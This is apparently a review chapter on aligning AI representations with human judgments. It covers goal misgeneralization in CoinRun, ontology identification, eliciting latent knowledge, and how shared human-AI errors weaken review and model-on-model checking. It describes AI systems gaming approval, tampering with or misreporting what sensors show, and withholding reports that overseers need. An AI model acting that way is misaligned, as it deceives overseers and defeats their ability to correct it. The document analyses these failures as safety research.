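Soft labels record that people disagree. If 80% of people call a harmless mushroom dangerous, a soft label of 0.8 stops the network from becoming certain of the mistake but still teaches it to prefer the wrong answer. Soft labels also don't record who disagreed. In the example with two kinds of annotator, the label would give each answer the same probability, even though each annotator's answer is predictable.

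Removing unwanted dimensions, such as those for race, is more direct. Developers could first delete one dimension at a time to find which most influences a choice, as E and colleagues did for object judgments. Overlap between dimensions limits both steps. In the face network, eight of the 22 dimensions had a correlation above 0.9 with another one. Deleting one dimension of such a pair understates its influence, and more than 81% of its variance can still be recovered from the other. After any removal, researchers should therefore train a simple classifier to check whether the network's features still reveal the trait. Removal can also destroy useful information, such as age, which may matter in a medical image.

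Another option is to use human data as a prior, an initial assumption that evidence can overrule, instead of a fixed target. Suppose the human rating of 6 for the red mushroom counts as much as ten accurate measurements of 2. After n measurements, the estimate is

(10 × 6 + n × 2)/(10 + n)

which is 4 after ten measurements and 2.4 after 90. With a fixed λ on the average loss, by contrast, the same share of the human error remains however much data the network sees. The eye-tracking experiments support the general idea, since the model whose training treated fixations as optional hints was more accurate than the one that had to follow them all. But a prior helps only if later evidence is better than the human data. Nobody can measure the trustworthiness of a computer-generated face, and past hiring decisions may contain the same stereotypes as the ratings.

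Sampling more widely can correct biases particular to one population. Psych-101 draws mainly on educated people in industrialized Western countries, according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, and Centaur's developers plan to quadruple the data and include a broader range of participants. Adding people does little if researchers average all the responses. With 900 participants from one country and 100 from another, the average moves only a tenth of the way toward the second group, so researchers need to record where responses came from and evaluate each group separately. They also need to vary the material that participants judge. In the 2022 study, predictions of which faces people would perceive as Black were unusually far below the accuracy that the raters' consistency allowed, and Peterson and colleagues attribute this more to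 the selection of faces than to the selection of raters.

A broader sample of raters cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. Peterson's group cites evidence that impressions of traits such as trustworthiness are consistent around the world, even though they are generally inaccurate. Recruiting raters from more countries might change which faces count as familiar, but it probably wouldn't change the stereotype of a trustworthy face.

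## Whether shared concepts lead to the intended objective

Suppose training on human data produces a system that represents coins, diamonds and people much as humans do, without copying human mistakes. If the system acts in the world, it also has to learn an objective. Shared concepts might help, because designers who want a system to collect coins could start with one that already represents coins. But a system can have the right concept and still pursue a different objective.

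### An instruction about diamonds

An ontology here is the set of basic things that a model of the world contains. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a system's representation of the world correspond to the things people care about. Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* explains it with a system instructed to make as much diamond as possible. This goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

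Suppose the system's model contains only atoms and the bonds between them, and encodes each carbon atom as an object of type 6. The model has no entry for "diamond", but designers could tell the system to count every type-6 object bonded to exactly four others. This works only if they know how the model encodes atoms. A network that learned to predict camera images might hold the same information spread over thousands of features, with no list of atoms to search. The designers would then be unable to apply even a perfect definition of diamond.

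The instruction can also fail because the system's model changes. If the system discovers nuclear physics, its new, better model will contain protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects. A person would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital reports that nobody has a formula for making a system do the same.

If a system could only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of nuclear experiments would be a huge computer, made of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the system's camera shows. The system would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer. It is unclear what it would do in the real world.

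De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes translating the old goal into the new model. In the paper's example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. A program searches for the correspondence φ that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. The value of a new state s is

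U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s)·U_old(t)

where φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state t. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one almost with certainty, so the goal survived. The middle of the five locations corresponded to the old second location with a probability of 0.503 and to the old third with 0.496. If the goal had been to stand at the third of four locations, the middle would now be worth about 0.5 and the fourth location 1. That is a reasonable answer, but nothing in the original goal requires it. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

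A critic commenting on the Arbital article argues that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand. If a system learned from experience what a diamond is, the same learning process could keep track of diamonds as its model of physics improved. Training on human data relies on a similar idea. Designers use people's responses, rather than a written definition, to shape the system's features, and hope that "diamond" will be easy to find among them.

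### An argument for optimism

The argument that this would also improve a system's objective has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system builds its learned objective from the features it has.
2. Human-alignment training makes the intended concept one of these features, and makes it easy to use.
3. Training favours features that are easy to use.
4. Human-alignment training therefore makes the intended objective more likely.

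The claim that objectives come from existing features is true by design if the features stay fixed while the system learns what to pursue. In most reinforcement learning, however, the features keep changing, and a system can develop new ones that help it earn reward. Later training may also weaken the features learned from human data.

Human-alignment training can teach a network the intended concept only if the human data cover it. For example, judgments about photographs of objects contain little information about honesty or consent. Even with a high alignment score, a network may lack a concept that the data cover, because some similarity measures barely change with small components of the representation.

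The claim that training favours easy features has the most support. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* predicts that agents will tend to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective when the proxy is simpler or gives them something to aim for more often. The paper's experiments also show why this does not mean that shared concepts lead to the intended objective.

### The coin at the end of the level

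The best-known of these experiments used CoinRun, the video game described earlier, where an agent trained to collect a coin ran past it to the end of the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin in every level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes reach it by chance. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels with randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

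Both objectives use concepts that people have. A person who knew only the training levels and their rewards could not work out which objective the designers meant. Human-like features would include both the coin and the right-hand end of the level, so having such features does not determine which objective the network learns.

The person might guess that the coin matters, because games usually reward players for collecting coins. That guess relies on knowledge about what people want, which isn't recorded in judgments of how similar two pictures are. Gaze recordings or masks of relevant objects, like those that helped driving agents and robots ignore distractions, might contain some of this knowledge. The kind of human data used therefore matters more here than how human-like the representation is overall.

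The agent also may not have had a single objective. It consisted of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had apparently learned to assign a high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, which may require very few features of the image.

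The problem largely disappeared when going to the end of a training level no longer earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Human-like features might still reduce the number of levels with randomly placed coins that an agent needs. Researchers could test this by training agents with features shaped by real human data, features shaped by shuffled human data, and ordinary features, while varying the share of these levels from 0% to 2%. At 0%, the rewards contain no information about which objective is right, so any difference between the agents would have to come from which objective their features make easier to learn.

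### Easier than the alternatives

A small calculation shows what human data would have to change. Suppose an agent predicts reward from two features, one for the coin with strength a and one for the end of the level with strength b:

prediction = w_coin·a + w_end·b

In training, the coin and end-of-level features are always both present when the agent receives a reward of 1. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes w_coin in proportion to a and w_end in proportion to b. Once the prediction reaches 1, the coin accounts for a²/(a² + b²) of it and the end of the level for the rest. When the coin and the end of the level are later in different places, the agent goes wherever it predicts more reward.

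| Strength of coin feature | Strength of end feature | Reward predicted at the coin | Reward predicted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Doubling the strength of the coin feature helps, but the agent still runs to the end. It pursues the coin only when the coin feature is stronger than the competing feature. If human-alignment training doubles the strength of both, the agent's behavior doesn't change. The argument that shared concepts lead to the intended objective therefore needs the stronger premise that human data make the intended concept easier to use than its competitors.

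The premise that shared concepts lead to the intended objective is most plausible when the competing feature is something people ignore, such as a single coloured pixel or a faint texture. In that case, human data may strengthen the intended feature and weaken the competing one. The premise is least plausible when the competing feature is another ordinary concept.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes experiments with competitors of this second kind. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When tested in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Human data that emphasize shape might have led it to the red line instead, but that would be an improvement only if the designers had wanted it to reach lines rather than yellow objects.

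In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because they were a more frequent target than the reward. A more human-like representation of chests would not remove this reason to pursue keys.

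### Learning values from similarities

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for a link between representations and values. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, giving each of the 1,225 pairs more than 20 ratings. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and popularity, with 20 people per quality.

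The researchers took the similarities between the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning agent as its fixed representation. In each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose one of several available actions and received a slightly noisy version of its human rating. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25. The theory behind the experiment predicts the ratings of new actions as

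ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y

where y holds the known ratings, K the similarities among the known actions, and K* the similarities between known and new ones. Suppose the agent knows that stealing has a rating of 10 and buying coffee 60, and that these two actions have a similarity of zero. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its similarities to stealing and buying coffee are 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. A model that groups actions by whether they involve a purchase might give similarities of 0.1 and 0.9. The prediction is then 55, above the cutoff of 50 that the study used for bad actions.

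The language models' similarities correlated with the human ones at only 0.06 to 0.40. The table shows how strongly this agreement was associated with the agents' average score on new actions.

| Quality | Correlation between representational alignment and score |
|---|---|
| Morality | 0.631 |
| Integrity | 0.610 |
| Loyalty | 0.598 |
| Social status | 0.550 |
| Compassion | 0.533 |
| Popularity | 0.453 |
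| Honesty | 0.405 |
| Fairness | 0.353 |
| Enjoyability | 0.225 |
| Difficulty | −0.241 |

The researchers report that nearly all of these associations are highly significant. But elsewhere in the study they report the same for correlations as low as 0.13, which could not be highly significant with only 20 models. The calculation apparently treats the 100 runs of each model as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

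Two further experiments give better evidence that the similarities caused the difference. When Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarities toward the human ones, every model's performance improved. They also built similarities from the length of each description. Agents with these similarities chose bad actions 438 times on the morality test, compared with 18 times for agents with human similarities. But the agents with length-based similarities did better while learning to predict length, so human similarities are not best for every objective.

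The effect was much weaker in nine chat models that chose actions directly from their descriptions. The correlation between alignment and score was 0.1, probably because these models almost never chose immoral actions anyway.

The study supports the claim that human-like representations make human values easier to learn, but they seem to make other human concerns easier to learn too. The correlation was higher for popularity than for honesty, and higher still for social status. An agent with human-like similarities can quickly learn to do what makes someone popular if that earns reward. None of the experiments gave two objectives the same reward in training and then separated them, as was done in CoinRun, so they can't show which one such an agent would learn. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

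### Concepts that the other person lacks

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can try to align their values. An earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), tests a version of this claim in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone wants by watching them act.

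In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can only reach through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The experiments used grids with two goals and blocks that people could cross only at faintly marked squares. Someone who overlooked these squares could reach the preferred goal in just one of three grids. Suppose that people make the expected choice 90% of the time. A reward-only observer, who assumes that the person knows about the squares, calculates

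prefers the bakery: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

prefers the restaurant: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

and is therefore 90% confident in the wrong answer. A joint observer also considers that the person may have overlooked the squares. If so, the probability of the three choices is 0.9³ = 0.729 for someone who prefers the bakery and 0.081 for someone who prefers the restaurant. If all four combinations of preference and knowledge were equally likely beforehand, the joint observer is 82% confident that the person prefers the bakery.

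The researchers found the same pattern in their simulations. They also showed the paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% of them inferred the right preference, and at least 98% did so in three easier ones. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's. These correlations come from only four cases, so the confident error in the difficult case is better evidence than the difference between the two correlations.

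The paper also derives a limit on how much the reward-only observer can lose from its mistake. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the relative weight of a reward that comes one step later. This factor is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so a small misunderstanding of what someone knows can matter far more in long tasks.

This is good evidence that an observer needs to model a person's concepts, but weaker evidence for training a system to share them. The joint model succeeded because it represented both the marked squares and the possibility that someone had overlooked them. A system that represented the grid exactly as Alice did would lack the information about the unlocked building, so it could not lead her to the bakery. A human-alignment term that penalizes every departure from human responses might remove this kind of information. The researchers also specified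 in the joint model which concept people might lack, and they acknowledge that such a hand-written list would not be enough in realistic settings.

### Pursuing approval instead

If people's judgments provide the reward, a system can also learn to pursue their approval. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide that most of the pictures don't show. People rank a world lower only when they notice mass graves, so the AI may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news.

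Wentworth attributes this to people caring about things they have to infer. They want others to be happy, not just look happy, but their ratings can depend only on what they believe.

Approval is a more dangerous proxy than going right in CoinRun, which earned the same reward during training as the intended objective. Pursuing approval earns more reward than pursuing what people actually want whenever people make mistakes. Suppose people judge 1,000 outcomes and are wrong about 20 of them. A system that pursues what they actually want earns approval for 980, while one that pursues approval earns it for all 1,000.

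In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a related problem about what a system reports. One model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm looks for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may contain the information that this has happened. The challenge is to extract that information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the report, says in *ARC's first technical report* that the problem is closely related to ontology identification.

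Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond in a vault, and researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal activity, using correct answers that people supply for situations they understand. The reporter could learn direct translation, which puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. It could also become what *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images. Both give the same answers as long as people are right. But if someone steals the diamond and makes the cameras show it in place, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator must give the same answer whether the diamond is present or stolen if the images are identical.

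Human-like representations could make direct translation easier, because the predictor's representation of a diamond would be closer to the human concept. But they could also make human simulation easier, because a human simulator has to use human concepts. Much human-alignment data also consists of people's responses to images, and people respond in the same way to a real diamond and a convincing fake if both produce the same picture. These data teach a network what people would conclude from an image, which is what a human simulator has to predict. Human-like representations could therefore make either solution easier relative to the other, and none of these sources measures the effect.

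### Natural abstractions

Some researchers expect capable systems to develop many human concepts without human-alignment training. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world contains patterns so useful for prediction that very different learners will all come to represent them. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of trees. Even an alien or an AI with a radically different world model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about the others.

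*core assumptions of elk* argues that the search for direct translation assumes "diamond" is a natural abstraction for both humans and the predictor, and that the problem is unsolvable if it is not. Arbital's article expresses a similar hope that the best explanation of a system's observations will already contain a category for diamond that designers can find.

The comparison of 162 vision models described earlier gives the hypothesis some support, because the features that most models shared were also the ones people could interpret best. But those models learned from photographs people took, and some also from captions people wrote. They may have converged because their training data reflect what people notice, so the result is weak evidence about a system that learns from very different data.

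ARC prepares for a less favourable case, in which human and machine concepts may differ to any degree. Wentworth also doubts that every human concept has a machine counterpart. For example, people can care about the happiness of ghosts, but if ghosts don't exist, a better model of the world will contain nothing for that value to refer to. Another difficulty is that the boundaries of concepts such as "fair" or "person" depend partly on what people care about, so a system could predict the world well without drawing those boundaries in the same place.

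Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not determine the objective. Coins, walls and the direction "right" are all useful for predicting what happens in CoinRun. Similarly, representing both diamonds and things that look like diamonds on camera helps a system predict camera images.

If the hypothesis is right and every capable system represents trees, human similarity judgments about trees add little. Human data are more valuable for concepts that a system would not learn from prediction alone, such as fairness. But there is less reason to expect a system to extend human examples of these concepts to new cases as people would.

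### Cases that people have not decided

People's concepts sometimes don't settle a new case either. After discovering nuclear physics, the diamond-making system would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone who had never heard of neutrons could not have meant to include or exclude it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Scientists can describe a chimpanzee's brain and abilities in detail, but those facts do not determine how much people should care about it.

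Human data can't supply an answer that people have not yet worked out. If 55% of raters group chimpanzees with people, a system that learns from a soft label of 0.55 could treat it as the probability that a chimpanzee is a person and give a chimpanzee 55% of a person's moral weight. Hardly any raters may hold that view. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the broader difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

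Arbital suggests that a system should ask its programmers about ambiguous cases, especially when different interpretations would lead to different actions. To do this, the system must recognize that a case is ambiguous. The AligNet students became more uncertain on image triplets that took people longer to judge, which suggests that human data can help systems recognize ambiguity in familiar material. Whether this extends to cases like carbon-14 is unknown.

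The system also has to keep track of who its programmers are. If it defines them as objects made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could affect that definition. Finally, the programmers need to understand the case well enough to answer. *The Pointers Problem* notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world. Such a person would first have to learn what genes are, and the system's explanation could influence their answer.

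## Human-like errors and human oversight

People who supervise an AI system usually can't inspect its objective, so they judge it by its behavior, including its mistakes. Training on human data may change those mistakes. DT Next's *Vision gap*, an article by specialists in visual perception, gives the example of a photo of a hairless cat. A system that relies on texture may take the cat for an elephant, whereas one with more human-like vision might take it for a tiger. The second mistake is easier to understand, but a human supervisor is also more likely to make it.

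### Mistakes that people can anticipate

A supervisor who expects a system to confuse similar animals can check those cases more carefully. People have practice predicting one another's behavior in this way, but that practice misleads them about current AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was a person and poorly when it was a language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives examples of how such guesses go wrong, including a model that calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question.

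A human-like mistake may also do less damage, but similarity is a poor guide to harm. An app that calls a cat a tiger will still be right that the animal eats meat. However, people are most likely to eat a poisonous mushroom when it looks like an edible one. Calling a mushroom a car is stranger but safer, because anyone who sees the answer will reject it.

Systems can be predictable without being human-like. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation, although a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's. In their experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded.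 Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose. Failing on the simplest diagrams is the less human-like pattern, but it had no significant effect on bids (23 cents versus 25). One possible reason is that both patterns were equally easy to notice.

### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether two parties tend to get the same items wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

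c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer is correct. It is 0 when errors overlap as much as expected by chance, 1 when both parties fail on exactly the same items, and negative when the errors overlap less than expected by chance.

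For images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a leading score on a benchmark of similarity to the brain, but its errors were much more like ResNet-50's (kappa 0.711) than like people's (0.066). The researchers add that even a high kappa would not prove that two systems work in the same way, since different methods can produce the same answers.

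Those networks are now old. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which image models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose a model and a human reviewer are each wrong on 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches the model's mistakes only on cases that the reviewer would have judged correctly alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both are right on 81%, so they agree on 82%. If instead their kappa is 0.5, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, or 91%. Because each still has a 10% error rate, the extra nine points divide equally between cases that both get right and cases that both get wrong. Both are then wrong on 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of cases.

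The table applies the same calculation to other values of kappa, including two from the 2020 experiment.

| Kappa | Wrong answers that pass review | Share of the model's errors missed | Correct answers the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 0.068 | 1.6% | 16% | 8.4% |
| 0.331 | 4.0% | 40% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 4.5% |

The last column shows a benefit of shared errors: the reviewer overrules the model's correct answers less often. But when kappa is 0.5, more than half of the model's errors pass review. Greater accuracy may not make up for this. If a model is wrong on only 5% of cases but has a kappa of 0.5 with the same reviewer, wrong answers pass review in 4% of all cases, compared with only 1% for the less accurate model with independent errors.

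Real reviews can go better or worse than this. Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer each party gave. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible answer, so that two different wrong answers do not count as agreement. If the model's wrong answer is "tiger" and the reviewer's is "lynx", the disagreement may prompt a second look. Human-like training might remove this protection too, by leading the model to the same wrong answer as the reviewer.

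Reviewers may also give up a correct judgment when they see the model's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with help from AI systems. Overall, teams missed correct advice 3.9% of the time when it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the time when they had started with the right answer. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed correct advice rose to 64.5%. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, they misled initially correct teams more than 10% of the time. A shared mistake therefore does more harm than the table suggests, because people treat the agreement as confirmation.

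### What a different partner adds

If a person and a machine fail on different cases, they may do better together than either does alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) explains why this result, called complementarity, is harder to achieve than improving on the person's unaided accuracy. A person can become more accurate by always following a more accurate AI, but then there is little reason to involve the person.

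Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to classify noisy photographs of 16 kinds of objects and rate their confidence. Five networks classified the same 4,800 images. The researchers used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, and counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both other kinds of pair. Mixed pairs often did so when the person and the network were about equally accurate, even if one was somewhat worse. When the network was much less accurate, as AlexNet was, two people could do better than a mixed pair.

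The advantage came from how the errors were related. The scores underlying two people's answers had a correlation of about 0.7, as did those of two networks, but the correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4. For two equally accurate partners, the theory gives

r = d·√(2/(1 + ρ))

where d is how well each partner alone distinguishes right labels from wrong ones, r is how well the pair does, and ρ is the correlation. The pair is about 8% better than either partner if ρ is 0.7 and 20% better if it is 0.4. If ρ is 1, the second partner adds nothing. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and they contrast this with the aim of building models that mimic how people think.

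In that study, an algorithm combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whom to believe. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows how much choosing well between people and recent language models could improve accuracy. On questions about AI safety, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the main model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, compared with 0.60 for two models, Sonnet and Gemini. People were therefore the more useful second opinion, although they were slightly less accurate.

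It may be difficult to add this independence later. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on forecasting tasks, current models do not naturally have the pattern of errors that complementarity requires, and that prompting them to err differently from people had limited effect. The paper suggests that the change may have to come earlier in training, when a human-alignment term would push in the opposite direction. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that no single model can be best both at agreeing with people and at compensating for their mistakes if people are imperfect and the two goals call for different models.

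### AI systems that check each other

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, and shared errors matter there too. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model had got 51% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model only 41%.

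The group also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. All three results are correlations, and the researchers note that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

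Training several models on the same human data could strengthen this tendency. After AligNet training, most of the student models shared more features with other models, but nobody appears to have measured whether their errors also became more alike. A team should measure this before using one such model to check another.

### Learning when a system fails

Supervisors can compensate for a system's errors if they learn when it makes them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with an online game in which workers checked objects for defects, helped by a simulated AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and computing the answer without Marvin earned nothing, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when Marvin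 failed.

Workers learned simple rules fairly well. In one version, Marvin always failed on small circles, and a worker who at first distrusted only small red circles eventually realised that colour was irrelevant. Teams did worse when two such rules described the failures, or when the objects had more features. Random exceptions also made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so ordinary users may find even simple rules harder to learn.

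Failing on small circles is not a human weakness, so people can learn an AI's errors even when those errors differ from their own. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a stranger case, in which an AI in a strategy game stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this lured their enemies out of that corner.

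Changing a system's errors can cause problems even if the new errors are more human-like. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes earlier results in which a more accurate update made the human-AI team perform worse, because the updated system failed on cases where users had learned to trust it. The paper argues for updates that stay compatible with users' expectations. Developers who add human-alignment training to a deployed system should therefore check which previously correct answers are now wrong.

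### When shared representations help people learn

The case for human-like representations is stronger when a system has to explain something. In experiments from *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins et al., 2024), a machine teacher had a grid of items and showed a student one labelled example of each class. The student guessed the other labels, for instance by copying the label of the nearest example. If the items were arranged differently on the student's grid, an example that was helpful on the teacher's grid could mislead the student.

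In tests with 480 people, alignment could make up for many errors. Students learned about as accurately from a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 as from one that was wrong about 40% of the labels but had an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rates after collecting the data, and each student had only one lesson. The students also had no indication of how reliable the teacher was. This makes the result less reassuring for oversight, since a system that communicates well can pass on its mistakes just as effectively.

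A teacher doesn't have to share the student's representation to communicate well. In simulations, the researchers tested teachers that modelled each student's grid and chose examples to suit it. This worked well for one student but less well for a class of students with different grids. A supervisor's assistant could likewise form its judgments independently and then explain them in terms the supervisor understands.

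### Trust that the system has not earned

Familiar mistakes may also make people trust a system too much. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of tutoring, one student attributed an AI's grading mistake to its limited memory, while another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility. Two remarks don't establish a pattern, but the paper also cites a 2003 study in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make an error, and regained some when they learned why the error had happened. A human-like mistake, such as taking a cat for a tiger, seems to need no explanation because anyone might make it, so it may reduce trust less than a strange one would.

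That trust is justified only if the system's other mistakes are familiar too, and a few examples can't establish this. A network might confuse the same animals as people do in clear photographs and still fail in fog that would not trouble a person. Evidence that familiar mistakes mislead supervisors in this way is still indirect. In the diagram experiment, which comes closest to testing this, the strangeness of the errors had no significant effect on how much people would pay to use the tool.

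A more serious problem arises if supervisors treat familiar mistakes as evidence about a system's objective. Suppose a nature reserve uses an AI system to watch its cameras and warn rangers about tigers near villages. During training, the system earned reward when rangers marked a warning as useful. Rangers tended to dismiss a warning if the tiger had left by the time they arrived, so the system learned to withhold such warnings. It also occasionally mistakes a leopard for a tiger, as a ranger might. Rangers can see and correct these errors of perception, but the withheld warnings, which result from the wrong objective, never reach them for review.

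The system's familiar mistakes do not help the rangers detect an unintended objective. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the system has learned one. Its vision was trained on the same human judgments either way, so it is equally likely to confuse leopards with tigers whether or not its objective is right. After 100 such mistakes, the rangers should still put the chance at 10%. A high kappa does not help either, because it compares answers to questions such as "Is this a tiger?", which the system may answer as well as a ranger does even if its objective is wrong.

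To find the problem, the rangers would have to compare the warnings with complete recordings, including those from nights when the tiger left early. Independent human judgment may be particularly useful for catching this kind of failure. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people were right and the model was wrong on a relatively large share of the questions about deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its designers' goals.

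### Choosing the kind of error

Human-like errors are most useful when people have to act around a system before they can check its answer. A pedestrian can't study how a car's vision system fails, but may guess that it will have trouble seeing someone in dark clothes at night. Human-like errors also suit teaching, and low-risk tasks such as sorting family photographs, where a nearly correct label is often good enough and a wrong one is easy to fix.

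It is better for a system's errors to differ from people's when its job is to catch what people miss, or when their job is to catch what it misses. A second reader of medical scans adds little if it overlooks the same tumours as the first. The same is true of models that monitor other models, and of systems that review human decisions, especially if they have learned the human biases they are supposed to detect. Such a system should still be accurate, and its failures should follow a simple rule. A scan reader that fails only on images from one old machine would be easy to work with, because the hospital could send those images to a second doctor.

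Before choosing, developers can have reviewers judge a sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, and count how often a reviewer and the model give the same wrong answer. They can then repeat the test with the model's answers visible. If reviewers accept more of the model's wrong answers the second time, seeing those answers is also leading them to abandon correct judgments.
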